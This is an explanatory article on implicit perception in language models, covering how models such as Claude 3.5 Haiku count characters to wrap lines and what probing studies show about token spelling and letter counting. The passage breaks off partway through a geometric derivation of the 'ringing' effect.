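# Implicit perception in language models: the evidence and the methods of detection

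## What a language model receives, and what would count as perceiving

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A person reads a text as marks laid out on a page. For a model, software cuts the text into chunks called tokens, most of them words or parts of words, and passes the model only a single number for each. Some models still track properties that are not given in those numbers, such as how many characters a line holds or what a drawing made of punctuation depicts, even though nobody programmed them to. Implicit perception is a name for such abilities, and wrapping text at a fixed width is a good first example.

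In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied line wrapping in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models. One of their prompts is a short passage about choosing a metal, wrapped so that no line holds more than 50 characters. The last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters including spaces. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, it would bring the line to 51 characters, so a line break should come first. If the 13 is changed to 50, the element is tin, which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly breaks the line before "aluminum" and writes "tin" on the same line.

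Someone typing the passage would see the margin approaching, but the model has only the text, which does not explicitly give the line's current length (42 characters), the limit (50), or the number of letters in "aluminum" (eight). Even the exact limit can't be determined from the two finished lines above. They run to 49 and 47 characters, and the words that did not fit on them are consistent with any limit from 49 to 52. If the limit were 51 or 52, "aluminum" would have fitted. The model therefore has to estimate, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

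### Tokens, streams and heads

For a long time a token was more or less a word. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, explain why that changed. A vocabulary of whole words has no entry for a word that never appeared in training, so older systems had to replace each such word with an "unknown" token. Current systems mostly use pieces smaller than words, which keeps the vocabulary small and still lets the model run fast. A token's number is only its place in the vocabulary list. For example, "tin" might be number 4,817 and a semicolon number 26, but nobody could calculate from those numbers that "tin" has three characters and a semicolon has one.

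At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. During training for this task, called next-token prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Line breaks are tokens too, and the training text contains plenty of source code, old email and court rulings with fixed line widths, so a model predicts such text better if it can tell when a line is full.

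Most current language models use a transformer to turn token numbers into a prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design as a shared channel that many components read from and write to. The model first looks up each token number in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of a running total at that token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A final step turns the total at each position into probabilities for the next token.

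Most of the machinery works on one position at a time. Attention heads are the exception: they carry information from earlier positions to later ones. If xⱼ stands for the stream at position j, a head adds the following to the stream at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V · xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j (the shares for each i add up to one). The head's QK part computes these shares by comparing the stream at the two positions. Its OV part, the product W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable.

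It helps to ask what a transformer could do with no layers at all. Elhage and colleagues work through this case too. Such a model can only guess the next token from the present one, putting "Obama" after "Barack" and so on. It could never wrap text, because "called" is the same token whether it ends at character 12 of a line or at character 42. The length of a line is a fact about many tokens at once, and a model can only assemble it by moving information between positions. (How Claude 3.5 Haiku does so is a longer story, and its heads turn out to share the counting among themselves.)

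### Reading the vectors

Nobody labels the numbers in the residual stream, so researchers have to work out what they represent. A feature is a direction in these vectors that responds to one recognisable property of the text. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an old and very simple example, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The value of one neuron in it predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best sentiment predictors of the day. The network wrote negative reviews when Radford's group fixed that value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

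With a probe, the researcher instead picks a quantity in advance and trains a simple predictor, usually a linear one, to read it from the model's vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the number of characters since the last line break, using the stream just after an early layer, and got an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues point out that with thousands of dimensions to draw on, some linear combination will match some simple fact about the world even if the rest of the network never uses it. The probe shows that a researcher can extract the information, but not whether the model does.

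### Four conditions

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system uses. The retina's output, for example, contains the information an animal needs to identify the object in front of it, but the brain has to process that output much further before a simple readout could identify the object. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets similar requirements for representation in language models, and adds that a state that represents a property must also be able to misrepresent it.

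One can build a workable definition from these pieces. An implicit perceptual capacity is a learned ability that meets four conditions:

1. **Unstated.** The tokens do not state the property.
2. **Present.** The model estimates the property from the input it has now.
3. **Used.** The estimate affects what the model does.
4. **Unplanned.** Nobody built the ability in or made it a training goal.

It is hard to define which properties of an input are "unstated", since everything a model computes was in some sense already in the input. Li and colleagues suggest applying the same simple kind of readout to the raw input. If it recovers the property there too, the property should not be credited to the network. They warn that many impressive findings might fail this test. For instance, counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of gender and geography. The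 number of characters since the last line break does better on this test, though a property can be more or less unstated. Computing that number takes only addition if the token lengths and the position of the line break are given, but the model has to learn the lengths and find the line break.

The second condition covers Harding's point about error because an estimate can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the scene left to right. The light reaching the eye carries as much information as before, yet the person reaches to the wrong side. We can call this a mistake because a wrong estimate guides the reach, which we could not do from correlation alone. A model that breaks a line ten characters early makes the same kind of mistake.

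To show that a model uses information it represents internally, researchers have to intervene on that representation, as Radford's group did with the sentiment neuron. In a study of line wrapping, Gurnee and colleagues replaced part of the model's internal count with the average pattern for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

"Unplanned" is the condition most open to dispute. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training target was only ever the next token, and no character count appears in it. Nor can one read the count off the model's output, since a low probability of a line break is compatible with 12 characters on the line or with 30. Li and colleagues call an internal model of the world "emergent" when no simple function of the output would yield it, and the count looks emergent in this sense. One could still argue that Anthropic trained the model to count characters,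 because training rewards it for predicting line breaks. But if everything that helps with next-token prediction counts as planned, nothing a model learns is unplanned, and that seems to make "planned" too broad to be useful. There is a practical difference between an ability that engineers specified and can test for and one that they have to discover by chance. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that creators and users of large models were routinely discovering capabilities years after training.

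### An image encoder, a lemon and a line of text

Many current chatbots accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that the language model can take in. The encoder recovers information that no single pixel contains, it works on the picture at hand, and the chatbot's answer depends on the result. However, this is perception by design, because engineers added the encoder and trained it on images for this purpose. An encoder may well also pick up unplanned abilities, which would need to be judged separately. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) measures how close the vectors of a text-only model come to those of encoders trained only on images or only on audio.

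A text-only model asked what colour lemons are will answer yellow, even if the question follows ten pages of tax law. The answer comes from training and depends on nothing in the present input except the question. It is an example of sensory knowledge, a stored fact about how things look, sound or feel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind for testing AI systems against human abilities, makes a similar distinction. It defines perception as extracting and processing sensory information from the environment, and classes world knowledge as memory, describing it as information that is not tied to a specific episode.

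The two come apart in practice. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) put questions about perceptual knowledge to four pairs of models, each pair made up of a text-only model and a comparable one with image input. The models with image input did better by only 2.32 percentage points on average. In the largest pair the scores were 63.89% and 62.32%, against 86% for people. Four pairs is a small sample, but the ability to take in pictures evidently added little to what these models knew about appearances. There is a mismatch in the other direction as well. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models that take images neglect them on question-answering benchmarks, and models that take audio answer from the transcript rather than the voice. So a correct answer about how something looks or sounds is poor evidence that the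 model has perceived anything. One has to change the input and check that the answer changes with it. (How much text-only models can learn about the senses from descriptions is a separate dispute.)

Unlike the lemon, line length passes that check. The count rises with every token and the limit differs between documents, so the model has no fixed fact to remember. A model might have memorised where the lines break in a much-copied text such as the Gettysburg Address. To avoid this problem, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku was assigning high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width. This makes line tracking a strong candidate on all four conditions, though the argument for "unplanned" is the weakest.

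### What the word "perceive" commits one to

The candidates for perception in a language model are the layers after the tokenizer. Researchers often describe the early layers as "detokenizing" the input, and Gurnee and colleagues think it more apt to say that these layers perceive it. Some would reject the word "perception" altogether. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts human perception, which picks out objects, intentions and threats, with tokenization, which it describes as a mechanical slicing of text according to a fixed vocabulary. This describes tokenization correctly, but the tokenizer is the wrong place to look for perception, just as the retina is the wrong place to look for an animal's recognition of a face. The objection still has some force, because representing a count of characters is much simpler than perceiving a scene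 with people and dangers in it.

The four conditions define perceiving as a function the model performs, and they don't imply that it experiences anything. Burnell and colleagues likewise define their faculties by what a system can accomplish, not by how it does so. Harding is explicit that her criteria concern parts of a system representing properties of the input, which is a weaker claim than saying the whole system is aware of them. The definition also doesn't require that a model can report what it has estimated. A model might wrap text perfectly and still give the wrong number when a user asks how long the line is.

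## What tokens reveal about their letters

To keep track of how full a line is, a model needs some idea of how long each token is. But the model receives each token as a number, which doesn't encode the token's length or letters. Language models still learn a good deal of spelling, though they are notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

The spelling of "tin" is the same in every document, unlike the length of a line, so spelling is more like a stored fact, such as the colour of lemons. It becomes part of perception when the model has to apply it to the text at hand, for instance to add up token lengths or count the letters in a word a user has just typed.

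### The first probing studies

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, looked for spelling information in the embeddings alone, before any layer has run. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small language model that receives one embedding and writes out the token letter by letter. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% from GPT2-Medium and 40.9% from AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model.

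A probe this elaborate might produce plausible spellings without using the embeddings, so Itzhak and Levy also trained it on random vectors, and it spelled no token correctly. The probe might also spell "dogs" correctly only because "dog" was in the training set and the two embeddings are close. To limit this, they removed from the training set the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token and every token that shared its dictionary form. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%, so roughly half of the original success may have depended on these related tokens.

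Itzhak and Levy also ran the probe on GloVe, an older set of word vectors with no layers on top. GloVe captures little more than which words occur near each other, so this test is close to the check that Li and colleagues recommend. With the same filters, and whole words only, the probe spelled 1.6% of words from GloVe and 9.9% from RoBERTa-Base, so word co-occurrence explains only a small part of the result.

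Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, set the easier task of predicting whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one probe per letter, on sets in which half the tokens contained that letter. They reported an average F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of 93.7 for GPT-J, the best of the models they tested, compared with around 50 for random embeddings.

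That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that the published averages seem to be the results for the letter z alone, and rare letters are the easiest to detect. Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown supports this, since a, e, o and u score only between 83 and 86. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test for all letters, GPT-J reached 88.0% accuracy. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, which lowered the accuracy to 84.0%, still far above chance.

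### How spelling gets into the embeddings

One likely source of this knowledge is that tokenizers split the same word in different ways. In Kaushal and Mahowald's example, "dictionary" is a single token in GPT's vocabulary when a space comes before it. Without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary", the plural without a space becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model predicts better if it treats all of these as the same word. Learning which letters the tokens contain would cover all these equivalences, including those for splits not in its training data, so the model would not have to learn each one separately. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, is tokenized in over 200 different ways in a sixth of the Pile, a large training corpus.

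Kaushal and Mahowald tested the idea on simple word vectors. With GPT-J's usual tokenizer, the letter probes scored 63.2. When the researchers split 5% of words in another valid way, the score rose to 66.0, but at 50% it dropped to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely. The effect is small, and nobody has shown that it is the same size in a large model.

Sato and Sasano found that models can learn about letters in a way that doesn't depend on language. They replaced every letter in a training corpus with a random one and trained a small GPT-style model on the result. The letter probes should have scored 50% but scored 58.2%, because of how the tokenizer works. It starts from single letters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a priority list. If joining "t" and "h" is high on the list, a token ending in "t" will rarely come just before a token starting with "h"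 in the same word, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. A model that learns which tokens rarely appear side by side has therefore learned something about the letters at their edges. With a tokenizer whose rules Sato and Sasano set themselves, the probes reached 62.4% on random letters. The score fell to 50.1% when they swapped tokens at random to erase these patterns.

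Real words also limit which letters can appear where. English words rarely begin with "ck", for example. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano split every word into three-letter tokens, with any leftover letters forming a shorter one, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probes scored 80.3% on tokens from inside words, where the preceding letters limit what can follow, and 50.1% on tokens that begin a word.

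Inflection gives further clues. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of words overall, so a model that recognises adverbs can guess the letter. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes only on a token's likely part of speech and whether it was a name. These scored 61.2, compared with 49.7 for the control, and did best on "s" and "y", but they scored well below probes on the full embeddings. Sato and Sasano stripped endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" from the training text of a model with whole-word tokens, and the probe's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. It fell by about as much when they stopped the probe from using letter pairs associated with a meaning, such as the "sl" in "slip", "slide" and "slope".

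Training text also contains words spelled out letter by letter, alphabetical lists and spelling lessons. If models mostly memorised these, we would expect them to know common tokens best and first letters much better than later ones. Kaushal and Mahowald found that common tokens were, if anything, slightly harder, and that their probes detected second letters almost as often as first letters (94.5% versus 95.2%). Sato and Sasano still could not rule out some contribution from word lists. Rhyme is another plausible source, because poems put words like "light" and "night" in matching positions, but neither pair of researchers isolated its effect.

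It is unclear whether models would benefit from being taught to spell. Itzhak and Levy added spelling information to RoBERTa-Large's embeddings before training, but within 1,000 steps the model's learning curve was almost identical to that of a copy trained without it. However, they only set the starting values, which training could overwrite. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent improvements from adding letter information to embeddings, even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling.

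### From letters in store to a spelled word

Spelling a token takes much more knowledge than recognizing that it contains an "e". In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, three examples of words spelled letter by letter, then had them spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of the tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B, the weakest model, spelled 58.86% correctly.

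The embeddings alone would not have been enough for the models to spell correctly. Probes recovered the first letter from them over 80% of the time in every model except Amber, but did steadily worse on later letters. In LLaMA3-8B, the letters became much easier to recover a little under halfway through the network, and Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the layers rebuild the letter information the embedding lacks. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because they probed for each letter at the position where the model was about to write it, and the last layers of any model that spells correctly should contain that letter.

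In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated the letters a model stores with a word from those it works out when asked. They put the same word into two kinds of text: 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' and 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They then probed for the last letter at the word and at the end of the prompt, where the answer is due. They tested several letter properties this way in 16 openly available models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

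In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters even when the sentence contained no question. Around 70% of this information was already in the embedding, and the amount did not reliably grow with model size. Asking the question added a second signal at the answer position, in the later layers, which grew with model size. The answer position revealed less about the last letter than the word's own tokens did in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, but more in the 14-billion-parameter phi-4. Larger models may be doing more computation, or they may just be putting the information into a form that a linear probe can read. Acharya and colleagues leave this open, and since they did not intervene on the vectors, they can't say whether the models use either signal.

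The results for length were different. At the word itself, a linear probe for length did no better than a predictor given only the set of letters in the word. At the answer position, after three examples, the probe beat that predictor by 38 percentage points. So these models seem to work out a word's length when asked for it. This fits poorly with line wrapping, where the model needs the length of every token as it goes, without being asked. But the set of letters in a word already predicts its length fairly well, and a nonlinear probe might have found more.

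### Why a model that can spell still miscounts

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model has to register one in the first token and two in the last, add them, and write 3. A probe that detects an "r" in "berry" doesn't show whether the model registers one or two. Spelling the word out is easier because the model writes one letter at a time and can use the letters it has already written. A model that answers immediately has to find and add the r's in one pass through its layers.

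Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, put 10,000 such questions to LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to answer immediately. They did about as well as random guessing, which would score 33%. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the LLaMA models spread their answers evenly.

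Yet linear probes at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer, which their final layers then suppress. In Qwen2.5-3B, they estimate that two components of the last layer moved about 9% and 8% of the probability away from the right answer. But they measured this only on questions the model got wrong, where the output favoured a wrong answer by definition.

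Probes can also predict the count from shortcuts, as Acharya and colleagues found with their first set of counting questions. A word in which some letter occurs three times is usually long, so a predictor that saw only the word's length guessed the count correctly 44% of the time, against 31% for always giving the most common answer. About half of the questions with the answer 3 were about the letter "e", which gave the probe another shortcut. Only 2 of the 16 models' probes beat simple predictors like these. After Acharya and colleagues rebuilt the questions to remove the shortcuts, 14 beat them, by up to 26 points. Datta and colleagues had also balanced their words by count but not by length. They kept test words out of the training set, which prevents memorisation but leaves the length shortcut open. The models probably represent something about the count, but less than the 80% figure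 suggests.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) also argues that models represent the count but can't express it, because the direction that represents it is poorly aligned with the directions for writing digits. Retraining only the output weights for digits raised accuracy to between 60.7% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. A small adjustment to the attention heads, which act much earlier, gave 83.1% accuracy in free writing. This suggests that the fault isn't only in the output step, and the extra training may have taught the model something about counting.

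Tokenization only partly explains errors in counting letters. *CharBench* (2025), a set of character-level tests, found that counting accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer had split the word. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports something similar for counting the items in a list, where different model families give different wrong numbers for the same prompt, and lists broken into more tokens can be easier than lists of common words.

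How well current models answer questions about letters depends on whether they may think first. If a model writes the word out before answering, each letter becomes its own token, and Datta and colleagues note that even GPT-4 struggled without this kind of help or a software tool. Among the open models that Acharya and colleagues tested, the largest named a word's last letter almost perfectly after three examples. But on the rebuilt counting questions, models of every size were still 10 to 15 points less accurate than the probes. How far this applies to the leading chatbots is unclear. Datta and colleagues note that their results, from models of up to 9 billion parameters, don't show how systems much larger than that behave.

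### Reading the text as a picture

The tokenizer's hiding of letters seems to be only part of the problem, since a model that is shown the letters still often miscounts them. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images, 5,000 letter-counting questions both as ordinary text and as pictures of text. Accuracy was 57.99% with text and 63.83% with pictures, without retraining. It rose to 64.98% after they tuned the model to follow instructions in pictures.

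With 5,000 questions, chance could account for only a point or two, so the improvement is real for this model and these questions. The first two tests used the same weights, so the form of the input made the difference. It did so even though the untuned model was generally much worse at using pictures. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.91% to 32.31% when the questions came as images.

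Still, the model got more than a third of the counting questions wrong with the letters in view. Accuracy at unscrambling words, which also depends on letters, rose only from 10.94% to 11.87%, which could be chance. The pictures may help less than they seem to, because the encoder compresses the image so heavily that each vector covers about as much English as four ordinary tokens. It is also unclear exactly what the counting questions asked. They come from *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), which describes the task as counting a given letter but gives an example whose answer is a letter, the one that appears twice in "undertake".

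None of this is implicit perception, because engineers trained the image encoder to read. The comparison suggests that tokenization makes this small model somewhat less accurate at counting, but that most of its errors have other causes.

### Knowing what letters look like

A model could spell perfectly without having learned that O is round. If every letter in the training text were redrawn as its own arbitrary squiggle, the token numbers would be unchanged, so the model would learn the same things from them, and almost every route to spelling described above would work just as well. Knowledge of shapes has to come from other evidence, such as descriptions of letters or people typing "gr0und" because a zero looks like an "o". From substitutions like that, a model could learn that the two characters are interchangeable without learning that they look alike.

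Xing and colleagues replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the letters in MMLU questions with look-alikes, such as "â" for "a". A tokenizer treats these as different characters, so the resemblance is lost. The tuned model that read the questions as images lost much less accuracy than the one that read them as text. But it also had less accuracy to lose, since it scored 52.52% on the unaltered questions and the text-reading model scored 61.91%. The test also doesn't show how much the text-reading model has learned about letter shapes, because a model could recognise "â" from its use in French words.

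Chinese makes the distinction between spelling and shape harder to draw. The character 妈 ("mother") combines 女 ("woman") with 马 ("horse"), and 马 hints at the pronunciation. Kaushal and Mahowald left Chinese out because their probes would have needed a very different design, and Hiraoka and Inui cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues on whether models recognise the components of characters. Knowing that 妈 contains 女 is close to knowing how to spell and can be put into words in a dictionary, whereas knowing that 土 ("earth") and 士 ("scholar") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer is knowledge of shape. A good test would therefore use pairs that look alike but share no component, sound or meaning. A text-only model might still pass if it had read a list of commonly confused characters, which would be sensory knowledge of the same kind as knowing that lemons are yellow.

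## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

To measure how full a line is, a model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with attention heads, which are poorly suited to adding, and its estimate is usually off by a few characters. Gurnee and colleagues worked out most of the steps, from the token lengths in the embeddings to the final count.

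Because they had rewrapped the prose themselves, they knew how many characters the line contained up to and including each token. They could then average the model's residual stream over all tokens with a count of 42, all tokens with a count of 43, and so on. Each average covers tokens with many different meanings, so most of the difference between the averages should reflect position in the line.

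The model also wraps text reliably from about the third line on, so there was a working mechanism to find. It would make some errors even if it measured lines perfectly, because whether a break is due depends on the next word, which the model can only predict.

The researchers' other main tool was a sparse dictionary, a set of features that an automatic procedure learns without labels. The procedure searches for directions that can rebuild the model's activations with only a few of them active at a time. Theirs was a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary that covers several layers at once, and it had 10 million features. (These features also led them to the counting in the first place, after a start with probes alone had gone badly.)

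### From token lengths to a running count

The embeddings already contain information about each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues compared embeddings for tokens of 1 to 14 characters and found the lengths arranged roughly in a circle that also rises and falls in a third direction. These three directions captured 70% of the variance. The dictionary has features for short, medium and long tokens, and some tokens activate two of them. Some common tokens activate none of them, perhaps because the feature for that particular token includes its length. The circular arrangement may partly explain why Acharya and colleagues' linear probes found so little about length at the word itself, though they tested other models and whole words.

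The model next has to add up the token lengths. This is awkward for attention because a head's attention shares must sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of its inputs. If a head spread its attention evenly over the tokens in a line, it would compute their average length, which is about the same after five tokens as after fifteen.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose a head gives a fixed share of attention, α, to each token since the last line break, and all the rest to the line break itself. After j tokens, the line break gets 1 − αj. Suppose also that the head writes nothing for the line break, and that for a token with ℓ characters it writes ℓ times some fixed vector v. Its output is then

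(1 − αj) · 0 + α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) · v = α · (character count) · v

With α = 1/20, ten tokens totalling 42 characters would give 2.1v. The line break takes the remaining attention, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. The scheme stops working after 1/α tokens, here 20, because no attention is left.

The heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, do use the line break as a sink, but they are cruder than this. For some number of tokens after the break, a head attends only to the break. After that, it begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens, up to some maximum number, and the share left for the break shrinks to nothing. The head's output depends on where it is in this process. If s is the number of tokens for which it attends only to the break, and r is the maximum number it spreads over, then

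- with all its attention on the break, it writes an estimate of about s × 4 characters;
- with none of its attention on the break, it writes an estimate of about (s + r) × 4 characters, adjusted up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

The 4 is roughly the length of a typical token (median 4, mean about 4.5). So a layer 0 head mostly counts tokens, multiplies by an average length, and then makes a correction.

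To see which counts a head favours, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150. Together these probes assign a probability to every possible count. Each has its own direction in the residual stream, so comparing a head's output with the 150 directions shows which counts it makes more likely and which less. For a head called L0H1 (layer 0, head 1), the results were as follows:

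| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the line break | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Only tokens of average length | about 40 | |
| Only tokens, shorter than 4 characters | 10–35 | above 40 |
| Only tokens, 5 characters or longer | above 40 | 10–35 |

L0H1 attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens, when the line is probably no more than 15 or 20 characters long, which matches the first row. By about the eighth token, it has stopped attending to the break. Eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces, make 40 characters. Between those points, it divides its attention between the break and the tokens, and its output is a blend of the two.

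Two made-up lines show why the correction matters. "It is up to us to do so" and "Several government officials privately questioned whether another election" both have eight words. If each word is one token, a head that only counted tokens would estimate 40 characters for both, but the first has 23 and the second has 74. L0H1's correction moves both estimates in the right direction, though it doesn't indicate how far past 40 the second line is.

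L0H1 also does little to distinguish a line of 12 tokens from one of 20. By then it no longer attends to the line break, so its output reflects only the lengths of the last few tokens. Other heads work similarly but keep attending to the line break for longer, so they cover later parts of the line. Most of them also attend a little more to long tokens than to short ones.

The model then adds the heads' outputs together in the residual stream. Each layer 0 head's output varies almost entirely along one direction. But the heads change their output at different points in the text line, so the sum moves first in one direction, then in another and then in a third, which traces a curve. The layer 1 heads repeat the procedure, but they can use layer 0's estimate as well as the token lengths, and their individual outputs are already curved. Adding these outputs together makes the estimate sharper.

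Gurnee and colleagues measured the improvement by summing the heads' outputs and recording which of the 150 probe directions the sum matched best. The best match predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93 when they used only five important heads from layer 0, and 0.97 when they used 11 heads from the first two layers.

This description leaves out the MLPs, the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time. The researchers ignored them because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much. But a quarter of the attention heads' effect is still a fair amount, and nobody knows what the MLPs contribute.

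### Ten features with widening ranges

In layers 1 and 2, the dictionary represents the finished count with a small family of features. Two were active at the word "called" in the aluminum prompt. One seemed to respond at about 35–55 characters into a line and the other at about 45–65. These ranges must be approximate, since the count at "called" is 42, which is outside the second range. To look for more, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity of every feature at each character count and found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the line grew longer.

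Each of the ten features covers a wider range of counts than the one before, so the representation is finer near the start of a line than towards the end. The ranges overlap, and two features are active for most counts. As the count moves from the middle of one feature's range to the middle of the next, the first feature weakens and the second strengthens. Their relative strength shows how far along the count is, which allows ten features to represent 150 counts. When the researchers rebuilt the residual stream from these features alone, the result followed the real averages closely, with slight kinks near the features.

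Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and got features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, so the bigger dictionaries did not divide the line into many more pieces. They suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor. They did find another kind of splitting, in which three features all respond between about 20 and 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, one is more active in long lines, and one is more active near the end of the line. So "ten" is a fair summary of how the model's count varies along a line, but not the exact number of dictionary features that depend on that count.

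### A curve in six dimensions

If ten overlapping features fade into one another, the vectors they describe should lie along a continuous curve. To see that curve, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 150 average vectors from layer 2, one for each count. PCA finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three. Gurnee and colleagues call this a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space that represents a continuous quantity.

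The 95% figure applies to the averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual tokens. It doesn't mean that six dimensions capture 95% of the residual stream, which also has to represent the words, the grammar and everything else. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, so the helix isn't unique to Haiku.

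Two kinds of probe trained on the same vectors seem at first to give different impressions of how accurate the count is. The linear probe has an R² of 0.985, which sounds nearly perfect. The 150 logistic probes have a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which sounds poor when "aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one.

The two figures agree quite well, because the counts range so widely that an R² very close to 1 is compatible with being several characters out. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the predicted quantity. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, and an R² of 0.985 would leave an error of √0.015 times that, or 5.3 characters. Low counts are probably more common in the dataset, since every line passes through them and only some reach 100, and this would bring the error down to around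 4.

A linear probe can read the count well even though the count lies on a curve, because the curve advances fairly steadily in one direction as it turns. Similarly, a climber's height on a spiral staircase rises steadily as the stairs turn, so the height is enough to tell how far up the stairs the climber is. The probe picks out the direction of steady advance and ignores the turns. Its success is therefore no evidence that the model represents the count along a straight line, and Gurnee's group would have missed most of the geometry if they had stopped at the linear probe.

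### Why not a straight line, or 150 directions?

A straight line would represent the character count poorly, even though the model would only have to lengthen a vector as the count rises. Activations are noisy, so neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished. If the gap between 41 and 42 has to be at least δ, then 150 counts need a line at least 149δ long, and the vectors for late positions would be much longer than those for early ones. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which removes most of the information in a vector's length and leaves its direction. The directions of points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, which all 150 counts would have to share.

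At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own direction at right angles to all the others. This would use 150 dimensions for one modest task. It would also place 42 as far from 43 as from 142, and Gurnee and colleagues note that such a scheme works badly when the estimate is noisy.

A curve that winds through a few dimensions avoids both problems. Its points can all be about the same distance from the origin, so no vector has to be huge, and the winding keeps moderately distant counts well apart while leaving neighbours similar. The curve also makes counts easier to compare, because a linear operation can rotate it but can only stretch or shift numbers on a straight line. The heads that detect the end of a line of text depend on this rotation.

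### Where the ringing comes from

Gurnee and colleagues found that as two character counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. This is a side effect of fitting so many points into so few dimensions. Without it, one would expect the vector for 60 characters to be very similar to the one for 61, less similar to the one for 70, and unrelated to the one for 120. The pattern appeared in the average vectors, the probes' directions and the dictionary features. They call it ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples that can appear on either side of a sharp peak.

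Ringing follows from the geometry, and one can derive it for a simplified case. Suppose that the counts run around a circle of n = 150 points, so that there are no ends to worry about. We want one vector of length 1 for each point, similar to its close neighbours' vectors and at right angles to all the others. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and we can write f(d) for the similarity we want between points d steps apart. It is 1 when d is 0 and drops quickly to 0. Like any symmetrical pattern on a circle, f is a sum of waves:

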